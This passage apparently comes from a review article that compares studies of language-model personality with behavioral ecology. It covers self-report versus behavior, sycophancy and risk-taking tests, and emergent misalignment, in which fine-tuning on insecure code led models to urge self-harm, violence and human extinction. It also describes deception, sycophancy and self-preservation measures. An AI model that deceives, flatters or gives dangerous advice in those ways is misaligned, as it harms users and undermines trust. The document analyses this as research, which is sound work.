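Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared behavior in different conversations, using 11 models from eight developers. They adapted four tests from psychology:

- risk-taking: how many of 32 cards the model chooses to turn over when some cards win points and others lose them
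- sycophancy: how often the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a conflicting opinion
- honesty: how well the model's confidence in its factual answers matches their accuracy, and how its confidence changes on review
- implicit bias: how strongly the model associates social groups with stereotyped words

In the same-session condition, each model answered a questionnaire and then took the test in the same conversation. In the separate-session condition, it did them in two conversations that shared only a temperature, a seed and a system prompt. The study used 27 combinations of these settings.

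The main questionnaire covered a specific policy, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring to others when uncertain. Each test had two policies, which gave 54 observations per model. The questions were based on the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intentions to do a specific thing predict their behavior better than broad traits do. The models also completed a standard questionnaire on the Big Five, the personality traits psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

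| | Behavior, same session vs. separate | Self-report, same session vs. separate | Self-report with behavior, same session | Self-report with behavior, separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.98 | 0.52 | −0.59 | −0.66 |
| Honesty | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Risk-taking | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | −0.02 | 0.59 | 0.47 | −0.07 |

Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that training fixes implicit bias, while sycophancy depends on what is in the conversation. The average levels support this. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models changed their answers to the dilemmas 55 percent of the time. They did so 43 percent of the time after questions about deferring to others, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention deferring to others, lowered the rate to 17 percent. It also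 raised the average number of cards turned over from 8.9 to 13.2. The questionnaire changed the behavior it was supposed to predict, much as the stress of one test can affect an animal's behavior in the next.

The correlations are harder to interpret because the researchers calculated them across settings within each model, then averaged them over the 11 models. A correlation of 0.98 therefore means that a given model was most biased in the same settings in both sessions. It doesn't show that some models are consistently more biased than others, as repeatability would.

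The researchers' scoring may have exaggerated the contrast. For the correlations with self-reports, they scored how closely behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire. Suppose they used the same scores to compare sessions, and a model gives stereotyped answers 90 percent of the time whatever the settings. It would score 0.9 for matching a policy of fast, intuitive answers and 0.1 for matching a policy of unbiased ones. These scores would be the same in both sessions, so the correlation between sessions would be 1 even though no setting had a lasting effect.

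Strong negative correlations could arise in the same way. A model might never give in after questions about independence, give in 40 percent of the time after questions about deferring, and give in 90 percent of the time with no questionnaire. Its scores for matching the independent and deferential policies would then be 1 and 0.4 in the first session and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, a correlation of −1. Three of the models had correlations for sycophancy between −0.89 and −0.96, which would be surprising if the sessions were unrelated. The change in average levels is better evidence than the −0.02 that sycophancy depends on context.

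### What the self-reports predicted

Within one conversation, models' answers to questions about specific policies predicted their behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding implicit bias. When the questions and the behavior tests were in separate conversations, the relationship held only partly for honesty and disappeared for sycophancy. For implicit bias, the correlation was negative in both conditions, so a model reported the strongest intention to avoid bias in the settings where its answers were most stereotyped.

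When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tests, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3 235B fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

The Big Five questionnaire predicted almost nothing in either condition. For the three tests other than implicit bias, the best correlations were 0.06 to 0.07, and all the intervals included zero. Unreliable answers don't explain this, because when the models played assigned characters, their answers to related questions agreed with each other about as well as people's do.

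To test whether a stronger identity would help, the researchers replaced the varied settings with 30 written characters. This changed the models' self-descriptions more reliably than their behavior. The models described themselves more consistently from one conversation to the next, with the correlation for openness, for example, rising from 0.01 to 0.61. But none of the nine models whose self-reports had failed to predict behavior in separate conversations improved enough to count as a success, and for honesty the average correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

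### Differences among the 11 models

These correlations within models correspond to r_within in research on behavioral syndromes. When r_within is weak, r_among may be strong or weak. For example, models with higher average neuroticism could always take fewer risks, even if each model's reported neuroticism didn't track its risk-taking from one setting to the next.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that pattern among the 11 models, with a standardized slope of 0.63 in the predicted direction. But this was one of eight combinations of trait and test, and contrary to the prediction, models that reported more openness were more biased. Neither result is secure with so few models and so many comparisons.

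The study also reports how much of the variance in each behavior lay among models, which is its nearest equivalent to repeatability. With the questionnaire in the same conversation and the settings varied, the shares were:

| Behavior | Share of variance among models |
|---|---|
| Confidence compared with accuracy | 0.83 |
| Consistency of confidence on review | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking | 0.54 |
| Implicit bias | 0.48 |
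| Sycophancy | 0.29 |

For implicit bias, the order is nearly the reverse of what the correlations between sessions would suggest. Implicit bias had by far the highest correlation within models, but differences among models accounted for only a moderate share of its variance. Most of the models gave strongly stereotyped answers, so knowing which model produced an answer doesn't help much in predicting it. An ecologist would not count a behavior that every individual shows steadily as part of any individual's personality.

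The shares for sycophancy and risk-taking are probably too low as estimates of repeatability, because the two policies were designed to push each model's behavior in opposite directions. Models turned over an average of 8.1 cards after questions about avoiding losses and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains. When the researchers varied the 30 characters instead and gave the questionnaire separately, 80 percent of the variance in risk-taking lay among models, so changing the model affected risk-taking much more than changing the character did. The corresponding shares for the other behaviors were 4 to 16 percent, but they apparently come from single trials rather than averages, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

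Kocielnik and colleagues also report intraclass correlations (another name for repeatability) of 0.98 to 1.00 for every behavior. These figures presumably describe averages over dozens or hundreds of observations per model, so the models could still vary considerably from one observation to the next. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 54 observations raises a repeatability of only 0.29 to 0.96.

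### Divorce, unemployment and a museum fire

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) made larger changes to the situation in *PTCBENCH*. They gave four models a Big Five questionnaire before and after telling each model it was in one of six places, such as a bar, or had experienced one of six life events, such as a divorce. They also tested two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which are programs that organize a model's work on a task.

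Without such a context, the scores hardly changed over five trials. After the imaginary divorce, GPT-4o mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism score rose by more than 14. These are large changes in self-description, but a model told that it has just divorced may be answering as a divorced person would. Yu and colleagues measured only one behavior in such contexts, GPT-OSS-120b's accuracy on reasoning tests. Its accuracy also changed, but that doesn't show whether a model that reports more neuroticism also behaves more anxiously.

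They also report that the models' responses to life events were often at least ten times as large as people's. This comparison is doubtful, because their table of average effects lists 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4 for divorce, close to the human value of 0.051, even though the model's scores changed greatly. The average may be small because increases in some traits canceled decreases in others.

Both agent frameworks ran on GPT-4o mini, but their baseline scores differed from the plain model's and from each other's. AutoGen's conscientiousness score also fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while the plain model's typically fell by about 2. A framework can evidently change both the height and the slope of a model's reaction norm, so results for a checkpoint may not apply to an agent built on it.

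In one part of the study, differences persisted even as scores changed. Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to have a low, medium or high level of each trait. Its neuroticism score was 13.5 with the low instruction and 55.1 with the high one. After the divorce, the low score rose by up to 6.2 points and the high one fell by 2.7, so the gap narrowed from about 42 points to 33 but the order stayed the same. Both scores started near the ends of the scale, so they had little room to move further apart.

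Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) observed conversations instead of using a questionnaire in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They wrote ten personas, one high and one low in each of the Big Five traits, and had each talk to a model without a persona. In one task, the persona was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller. In another, the persona and the model had to agree on which artworks to save first from a museum fire.

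| Persona | Reached agreement on the refund | Reached agreement on the artworks |
|---|---|---|
| High openness | 0% | 90% |
| Low openness | 0% | 50% |
| High conscientiousness | 10% | 50% |
| Low conscientiousness | 0% | 60% |
| High extraversion | 10% | 80% |
| Low extraversion | 20% | 40% |
| High agreeableness | 20% | 90% |
| Low agreeableness | 0% | 70% |
| High neuroticism | 0% | 90% |
| Low neuroticism | 10% | 30% |

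The two columns correlate at −0.21 across the ten personas, so knowing which personas agreed most often about the artworks would not have helped predict which would settle the refund. The estimate is very imprecise (95 percent interval about −0.74 to 0.48), and agreement on the refund was so rare that the personas could hardly differ on it.

Agreeableness was the exception. The agreeable persona reached agreement more often than the disagreeable one in both tasks. It also conceded more, giving up over 40 percent of the refund by the end, while the disagreeable persona mostly stayed below 10 percent. This is unsurprising because the prompt described the agreeable persona as "kind, cooperative, compassionate", and both tasks measured cooperation.

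Word choice was much steadier than agreement. In all four of the study's conversations, which also included small talk and comforting someone, the agreeable persona scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotional words and the disagreeable persona scored 4.6 or 4.7. Someone judging by style would therefore have found the personas very consistent, but would have found little consistency in outcomes.

Han and colleagues interpret the changes between tasks as adaptation to context, in line with Fleeson's account of traits as distributions of states. They may be right, but to distinguish adaptation from noise, they would have to compare two samples of each persona's behavior, as Shoda and colleagues did with the children at the summer camp.

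### Changing a trait from the inside

A model might behave consistently across situations because some internal feature affects its behavior in all of them. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for such features in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

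For each of the Big Five, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations, one typical of someone high in the trait and one of someone low in it. They then looked for features that were active for one kind of reaction but not the other. The one they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When they rewrote the reactions with different words and sentence structures, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature didn't depend on particular phrases. The feature for neuroticism was less robust. Its figures went from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101.

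Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's choices up or down on the corresponding trait in a separate set of situations. It also changed the model's performance on social tasks, improving some abilities and worsening others.

This resembles injecting fish with a hormone and finding that they become bolder in several contexts. That experiment would show that the hormone can link behaviors, but not that untreated fish differ because of it. Zhang and colleagues studied a single model, so they couldn't find out whether models with higher natural activity in such a feature behave differently from others. That would be difficult, since separately trained models don't share a set of features that researchers can match directly.

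### Estimates that are still missing

There is good evidence that language models are consistent over repeated answers. Models differ repeatably in how they rate words, how many ideas they produce, how original those ideas are and how their confidence relates to their accuracy. They also differ repeatably in risk-taking, although questionnaires earlier in the conversation affect it.

There is less evidence that models are consistent across contexts. Models rank in much the same order for originality and number of ideas when a researcher rewords the request, but the rewordings were all variations on one task. Implicit bias remains high whether or not a questionnaire comes first, which is evidence of a stable level of bias more than of stable differences between models. Sycophancy depends so much on the preceding text that a single test is a poor guide to how often a model will give in elsewhere.

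For risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, none of these studies estimates how strongly models' average levels correlate between contexts. A buyer would need that figure to know whether the least sycophantic model in a test will also be the least sycophantic in a long conversation with a customer. Eleven models are too few to estimate it precisely. If their averages in two contexts correlated at 0.5, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 0.85. With 100 independent models it would run from 0.34 to 0.63, but there may not be that many models that are sufficiently independent.

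The studies also don't estimate how much models differ in predictability, although the creative tasks suggest that models do differ. Haase and colleagues report that Gemma 3 27B repeated certain phrases in 64 percent of its outputs, while 99.5 percent of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique. Repeating phrases isn't the same as having steady scores, but the 100 answers to each prompt would be enough to estimate a separate residual variance for each model. Highcock and Carter did this for individual lizards with about 11 tests each.

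Finally, most of these studies measured short exchanges. The agent frameworks that Yu and colleagues tested only answered questionnaires, and Kocielnik and colleagues caution that longer tasks with tools may give different results. An agent that works for hours fills its context with its own earlier decisions. If a few answers to a personality questionnaire can cut sycophancy from 55 to 17 percent, several hours of accumulated text could change a model's behavior much more. Researchers would need to test the same agents at several points in many separate runs to find out whether the differences between them last.

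## Emergent misalignment as a possible behavioral syndrome

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. In about 6,000 training examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security flaws and didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, and some of its answers were harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples in which the model told users to give themselves electric shocks, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. *Nature* published Betley and colleagues' study in January 2026.

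Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers picked the eight after the fact because they showed interesting behavior (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*), so the lower figure is a better guide to how broadly the model had changed.

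Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered. This result doesn't hold in every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion weights, misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version.

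### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Emergent misalignment resembles a behavioral syndrome because several behaviors shift together across contexts. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, misalignment rose on all six of their tests. It rose by 23.1 percentage points for deception, by 19.5 points on a test of common falsehoods, and by 13.4 points on their own set of 240 unfinished sentences, which covered subjects from violence to self-preservation.

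But a syndrome is a correlation among individuals, and this experiment compares one model before and after training. Even if the two checkpoints count as individuals, two are too few to test for a syndrome, because any two behaviors that differ between them correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

Adding more models doesn't help if researchers pool fine-tuned models with ordinary ones. Suppose they test 50 ordinary models and 50 fine-tuned on bad examples. Within each group, deception and harmful advice are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but fine-tuning has raised both by 2. The correlation across all 100 models is then 0.5. The pooled population meets the definition of a behavioral syndrome, but only because fine-tuning raised both behaviors. Pooling honeybee queens and workers would produce the same kind of correlation.

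### A correlated response to training

A closer biological parallel is a correlated response to selection, in which selection for boldness also raises aggression because some genes affect both. Fine-tuning can do something similar within a single model. For a small training step,

change in a behavior ≈ sum over all weights of (change in the weight × effect of that weight on the behavior)

If the weight changes that make insecure code more likely also make harmful advice more likely, training on insecure code will increase both, even though none of the training examples contained harmful advice. The summed effect of these changes on harmful advice has the same role as the genetic covariance multiplied by the strength of selection in the equations for boldness and aggression. The main difference is that a genetic covariance describes variation among the animals in a population, whereas the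 sum describes how two behaviors depend on the same weights in one model. A correlated response can therefore occur in a single language model, and observing it there doesn't show that a population of models has a syndrome.

Nadaf calculated this sum for the first training step to get the change in the model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one in each of 75 groups of prompts. In 69 percent of the groups, insecure code pushed the preference toward misaligned answers more than the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that the two versions shared, and harmless chat pushed in the same direction slightly more than insecure code. The first step therefore shows a correlated response, but most of it is unrelated to bad intentions.

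Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the narrow task before they became detectably misaligned. They saved checkpoints throughout the training of several models and looked for the last one at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. At that point, the models had learned 93 percent of the task on average. Some misalignment may have been present earlier but too small to detect. Still, the result suggests that the two behaviors become more closely linked as training goes on. If their covariance were fixed, they should change in proportion from the start.

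### The data that a syndrome claim needs

To show that misaligned behaviors form a syndrome, researchers would need:

- many separately trained models that have had the same kind of treatment, so that the treatment itself can't produce the correlation
- several behaviors, each measured outside the subject of the fine-tuning
- repeated tests of every model in separate conversations, to separate lasting differences from chance
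- the correlations among the models' average levels, with intervals that reflect the number of independent models

One way to get such a population is to fine-tune the same model on the same examples many times, changing only the training seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Unlike a sampling seed, a training seed changes the weights and so produces a new individual. The resulting models would be the nearest equivalent of the clonal mollies. If the most deceptive models were also the most abusive, the population would have a syndrome, though the result would apply only to descendants of that one model.

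Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds, and another three were with one seed. The ranking of these five by effect size was still the same for both seeds, except that the third and fourth models changed places. Susceptibility may therefore be repeatable among models, but two runs of five models, chosen because they showed an effect, can't establish it.

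Domingues and colleagues come closest to having the necessary data on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 data sets, which gave 104 checkpoints, and measured eight behaviors with 3,202 test items. They removed items about the subject of the training data and compared most of the checkpoints with others trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. The table shows the average shift in four of the behaviors, as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a rise from 20 to 60 percent is a shift of 0.5.

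| Model | Dangerous content | Discrimination | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.083 | 0.207 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.105 | 0.224 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
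| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Across the eight models, the shifts in dangerous content and discrimination correlate at 0.97, and the shifts in deception and sycophancy correlate at 0.45. Without the most and least affected models, the first correlation falls to 0.87 and the second to −0.52. Some misaligned behaviors therefore seem to increase together across models, but others may not.

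These are correlations between changes, like correlations between the slopes of reaction norms. They show whether models that are susceptible in one way are also susceptible in another, not whether the more deceptive models are also the more abusive ones. There are also only eight starting models. Each combination of model and data set had a single training run, so the Domingues team's confidence intervals leave out variation between runs, as the team acknowledges.

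### A general factor in released models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, measured how behaviors correlate across models that nobody had deliberately misaligned. They tested 24 released models from nine developers on 37 behaviors, using 904 scenarios in which behaving well had some downside. A language model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better conduct. The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and 95.3 percent of the correlations were positive. The single weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences among models explained 60.2 percent of the variance.

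This is the best available evidence of a syndrome in language models, because it consists of correlations among individual models. Each score averages about 24 scenarios, so chance variation in single answers should have little effect. But with only 24 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.54 runs from 0.17 to 0.77. Models from the same developer also aren't independent, and with nine independent models the interval would run from −0.19 to 0.89, which includes zero.

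Capability explains part of the pattern. In the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had a capability index, the general component correlated with the index at 0.72. A typical behavior correlates with the component at about 0.78. If capability affects the behaviors only through the component, it correlates with a typical behavior at about 0.56 (0.72 × 0.78). The average correlation between behaviors among equally capable models would then be about 0.33 rather than 0.54.

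The rest may reflect how much each developer invests in safety training. A developer that works on honesty probably works on privacy and manipulation too, which would produce positive correlations even if improving one behavior did nothing for the others. Differences among animals in how much food they find can hide a trade-off between reproduction and survival in the same way.

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative weight on the general component, but at −0.11, with 24 models, the weight is too close to zero to support a conclusion in either direction. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that well-behaved models are less self-preserving. In their scheme, however, a high score means that a model handled the scenario well, so a negative weight would mean that well-behaved models handled self-preservation scenarios slightly worse.

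### A persona direction that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning produces a correlated response, some internal feature must link the behaviors. According to the persona selection model, that feature would be a malicious version of the Assistant.

Nadaf looked for such a feature in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the response was identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions, which together form a subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated domains, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

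Nadaf then tested whether the subspace caused misalignment, with these results:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the model's activity | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the untouched model, at the highest usable dose | 45.4% |

Adding less of the feature produced less misalignment, and adding a random direction of the same strength produced none. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because Nadaf both strengthened and weakened the feature.

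Removing the subspace also reduced the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach from 90 percent to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the disposition, in which case removing the disposition would remove the advice too. Or the intervention may make the model's answers more aligned in general. Nadaf measured the narrow behavior on the same alignment scale as the broad one, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

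Timing also mattered, since removing the subspace from the activity of an already fine-tuned model eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. All the results come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so they don't show whether the subspace came from its original training on text or from the assistant training.

### Is broad misalignment easier to learn?

A shared feature explains how narrow training could have broad effects, but not why the model learns to use that feature instead of learning only the narrow task. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broad solution is easier to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe Soligo and colleagues' evidence as measures of efficiency and stability. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice while varying how the size of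 the training steps changed over time. They found no schedule that taught the task equally well with meaningfully less broad misalignment.

This fits the claim, but it covers one model, one data set and one way of changing the training. Schreiber and Goldstein's early checkpoints are evidence that models can learn most of a narrow task before they become misaligned. Stopping early retained at least 90 percent of task performance in five of the seven runs that had become misaligned, and 75 to 87 percent in the other two. The broad solution may be easier to reach if training continues, but a model can learn to write insecure code without it.

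### The objection from ordinary generalization

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that the effect needs no malicious persona. It proposes that models generalize from their training examples to similar prompts, so harm should be greatest on the prompts that most resemble the training data.

To test this, Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from chatbot conversations and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, answers to the closer prompts were more harmful. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations look stronger than they would for single prompts, because the researchers averaged harm scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported each model's best layer. But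 the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers.

The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, the code caused much less misalignment than the original. Across all the data sets they reformatted, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. If the model were only learning that the assistant is malicious, the format should matter less.

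They also questioned whether one direction causes misalignment in every case. In one model, the direction they extracted after training on medical advice was similar to the one they extracted after training on financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 percent.

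This seems to contradict Nadaf's finding that three models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports had shifted in nearly the same direction. But Li and colleagues also found similar directions for different kinds of advice, so the disagreement is mostly about code.

Their last argument compares fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. Harm fell with distance in the fine-tuned models but, on average, not in the instructed ones. However, the correlation for instructed models ranged from −0.66, as strong as in the fine-tuned version of the same model, to +0.69, so the comparison is weak evidence against a persona.

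Emergent misalignment can involve both generalization and a shared persona feature. Li and colleagues predict which prompts will lead to harmful answers, and Nadaf identifies something inside the model that helps produce them. A malicious persona could become active mainly on prompts that resemble the training data, much as a child can be aggressive mainly after a warning. The objection does rule out a switch to one evil character that behaves the same way everywhere.

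### How uneven the shift is

Models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared each checkpoint's profile across eight behaviors with its misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The rate left 40.5 percent of the variance in the profiles unexplained, and 68 percent of checkpoint pairs with identical rates differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on Betley and colleagues' questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

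Models can also differ in how they describe themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful. But Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this depends on the training data. They fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples, asked each version 350 questions ten times, and had it choose whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

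| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The versions trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as any, yet always chose the description of the aligned system as their own. The version trained on insecure code picked its own answer over an alternative 97 percent of the time when its answer was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when its answer was very harmful. If all six versions had acquired the same malicious persona, their self-descriptions should have changed in the same way.

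The harmful answers were also inconsistent. Every version gave a harmful answer to a larger share of the questions over ten attempts than in one. Much of the variation is therefore within individuals, and a single test could miss it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Costa and Vicente had models from four families answer each question in a moral values questionnaire ten times as each of 100 characters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings on the scale 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before fine-tuning and 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code.

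Repeated answers from the same character to the same question also varied more after training on insecure code. Their typical spread roughly quadrupled, but it also grew about 2.5-fold after training on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for much of the instability. The differences between characters' average answers grew as well, by 70 percent. If characters had accounted for 95 percent of the variance in answers to a question before the insecure training, changes of this size would reduce their share to about 77 percent. The characters would have become less repeatable even though they had moved further apart, and R alone couldn't show both changes.

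A general loss of ability doesn't explain this well, since the models did about as well as before on a knowledge test. But the results concern characters that the models were told to play, so they don't show that the default Assistant now behaves less consistently with users than before.

### Constraint, and what "adaptive" could mean

Several findings resemble what the constraint hypothesis describes, in which behaviors change together because they share a mechanism. Nadaf could induce or prevent misalignment on many subjects by manipulating one small subspace, and three attempts to edit the weights after training failed to remove the disposition. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment to particular attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned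 model it examined.

The strictest form of the hypothesis fails for language models, as it did for sticklebacks. Most of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models learned to write insecure code without becoming consistently misaligned, and behavioral profiles vary with the training data. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed in Domingues and colleagues' tests, although their fine-tuning method may have reached too little of that model's unusual architecture. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that the shifts in behavior were sensitive to superficial features of the data. Response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. After equalizing the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. The behaviors therefore tend to occur together, but training can strengthen, weaken or prevent the link.

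The adaptive hypothesis applies only if something in training plays the role of natural selection. Fine-tuning on insecure code favors only changes that make the training examples more probable. Telling a bored user to do something dangerous doesn't help with that, so the harmful answers themselves aren't adaptive even in a loose sense. The broad mechanism behind them might be adaptive, if Soligo and colleagues are right that it is an easier way to fit the examples.

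"Adaptive" has a clearer meaning for the model's original training, which rewards accurate prediction of human writing. If authors who deceive people in one passage are more likely to harm them in another, a model that links the two behaviors will predict text better. Training could then favor the link, just as predation might favor a link between boldness and aggression. The link could later act as a constraint when someone fine-tunes the model on a narrow task.

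Researchers could test whether the link between writing insecure code and behaving badly in other ways comes from the training text by training small models from scratch. One group would learn from ordinary text and the other from text in which careless or malicious programmers were no more likely than anyone else to behave badly in other ways. Researchers would then fine-tune both groups on the same insecure code. If the link comes from the text, the second group should write equally insecure code but give fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions.

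## Behavior or self-report as the basis for language model traits

Unlike animals, language models can answer questions about themselves, so researchers who study them have to decide what the answers are worth. The argument for setting the answers aside and defining a model's traits as ecologists would has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A measure of a trait should predict what its subject does.
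2. Language models' self-reports often don't predict what the models do.
3. Researchers can estimate the repeatability of behavior without asking the subject about itself.
4. Researchers should therefore define a model's traits by its repeatable behavior.

People who use questionnaires mostly accept the first premise. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, made an early case for giving human questionnaires to models, partly because traits that models pick up from text might influence their behavior. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, avoid the premise by defining a model's personality as its pattern of questionnaire responses. But they gave 22 models 11 questionnaires because they worried that models might pass on traits such as narcissism to users, and whether models do this depends on how they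 behave in conversation.

### Do self-reports predict behavior?

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also took the tests of risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias that Kocielnik and colleagues later reused. Each model completed the questionnaires and tests 27 times, with different system prompts, temperatures and seeds. The researchers then checked whether each trait was related to each behavior in the direction that research on people predicts.

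About 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, more than the 5 percent expected by chance. But only 52 percent of those were in the predicted direction, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Qwen3 235B did best, with 82 percent of all its relationships in the predicted direction, and was the only model clearly above 50 percent.

Instructing the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on their sycophancy. Instructing them to show self-control likewise changed their self-reports but not how many cards they turned over.

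These relationships were within models, so they don't show whether self-reports can distinguish one model from another. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared the models with each other, and wrote new questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers, so that a poor result couldn't be attributed to the use of human concepts.

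The 25 models answered 300 questions 30 times each, and their answers formed five traits. Contreras then collected 100 ordinary answers from each model and had 151 people rate a sample of these answers for the same traits.

| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
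| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |
| Average | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 |

The models' self-reports were repeatable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, so inconsistent answers don't explain the result. Noise in the ratings doesn't seem to explain it either. Of the five traits, people rated guardedness most reliably, yet Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average while the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. With 25 models, the intervals for single traits are wide enough to include moderate correlations, but the average correlation across traits is probably below 0.2.

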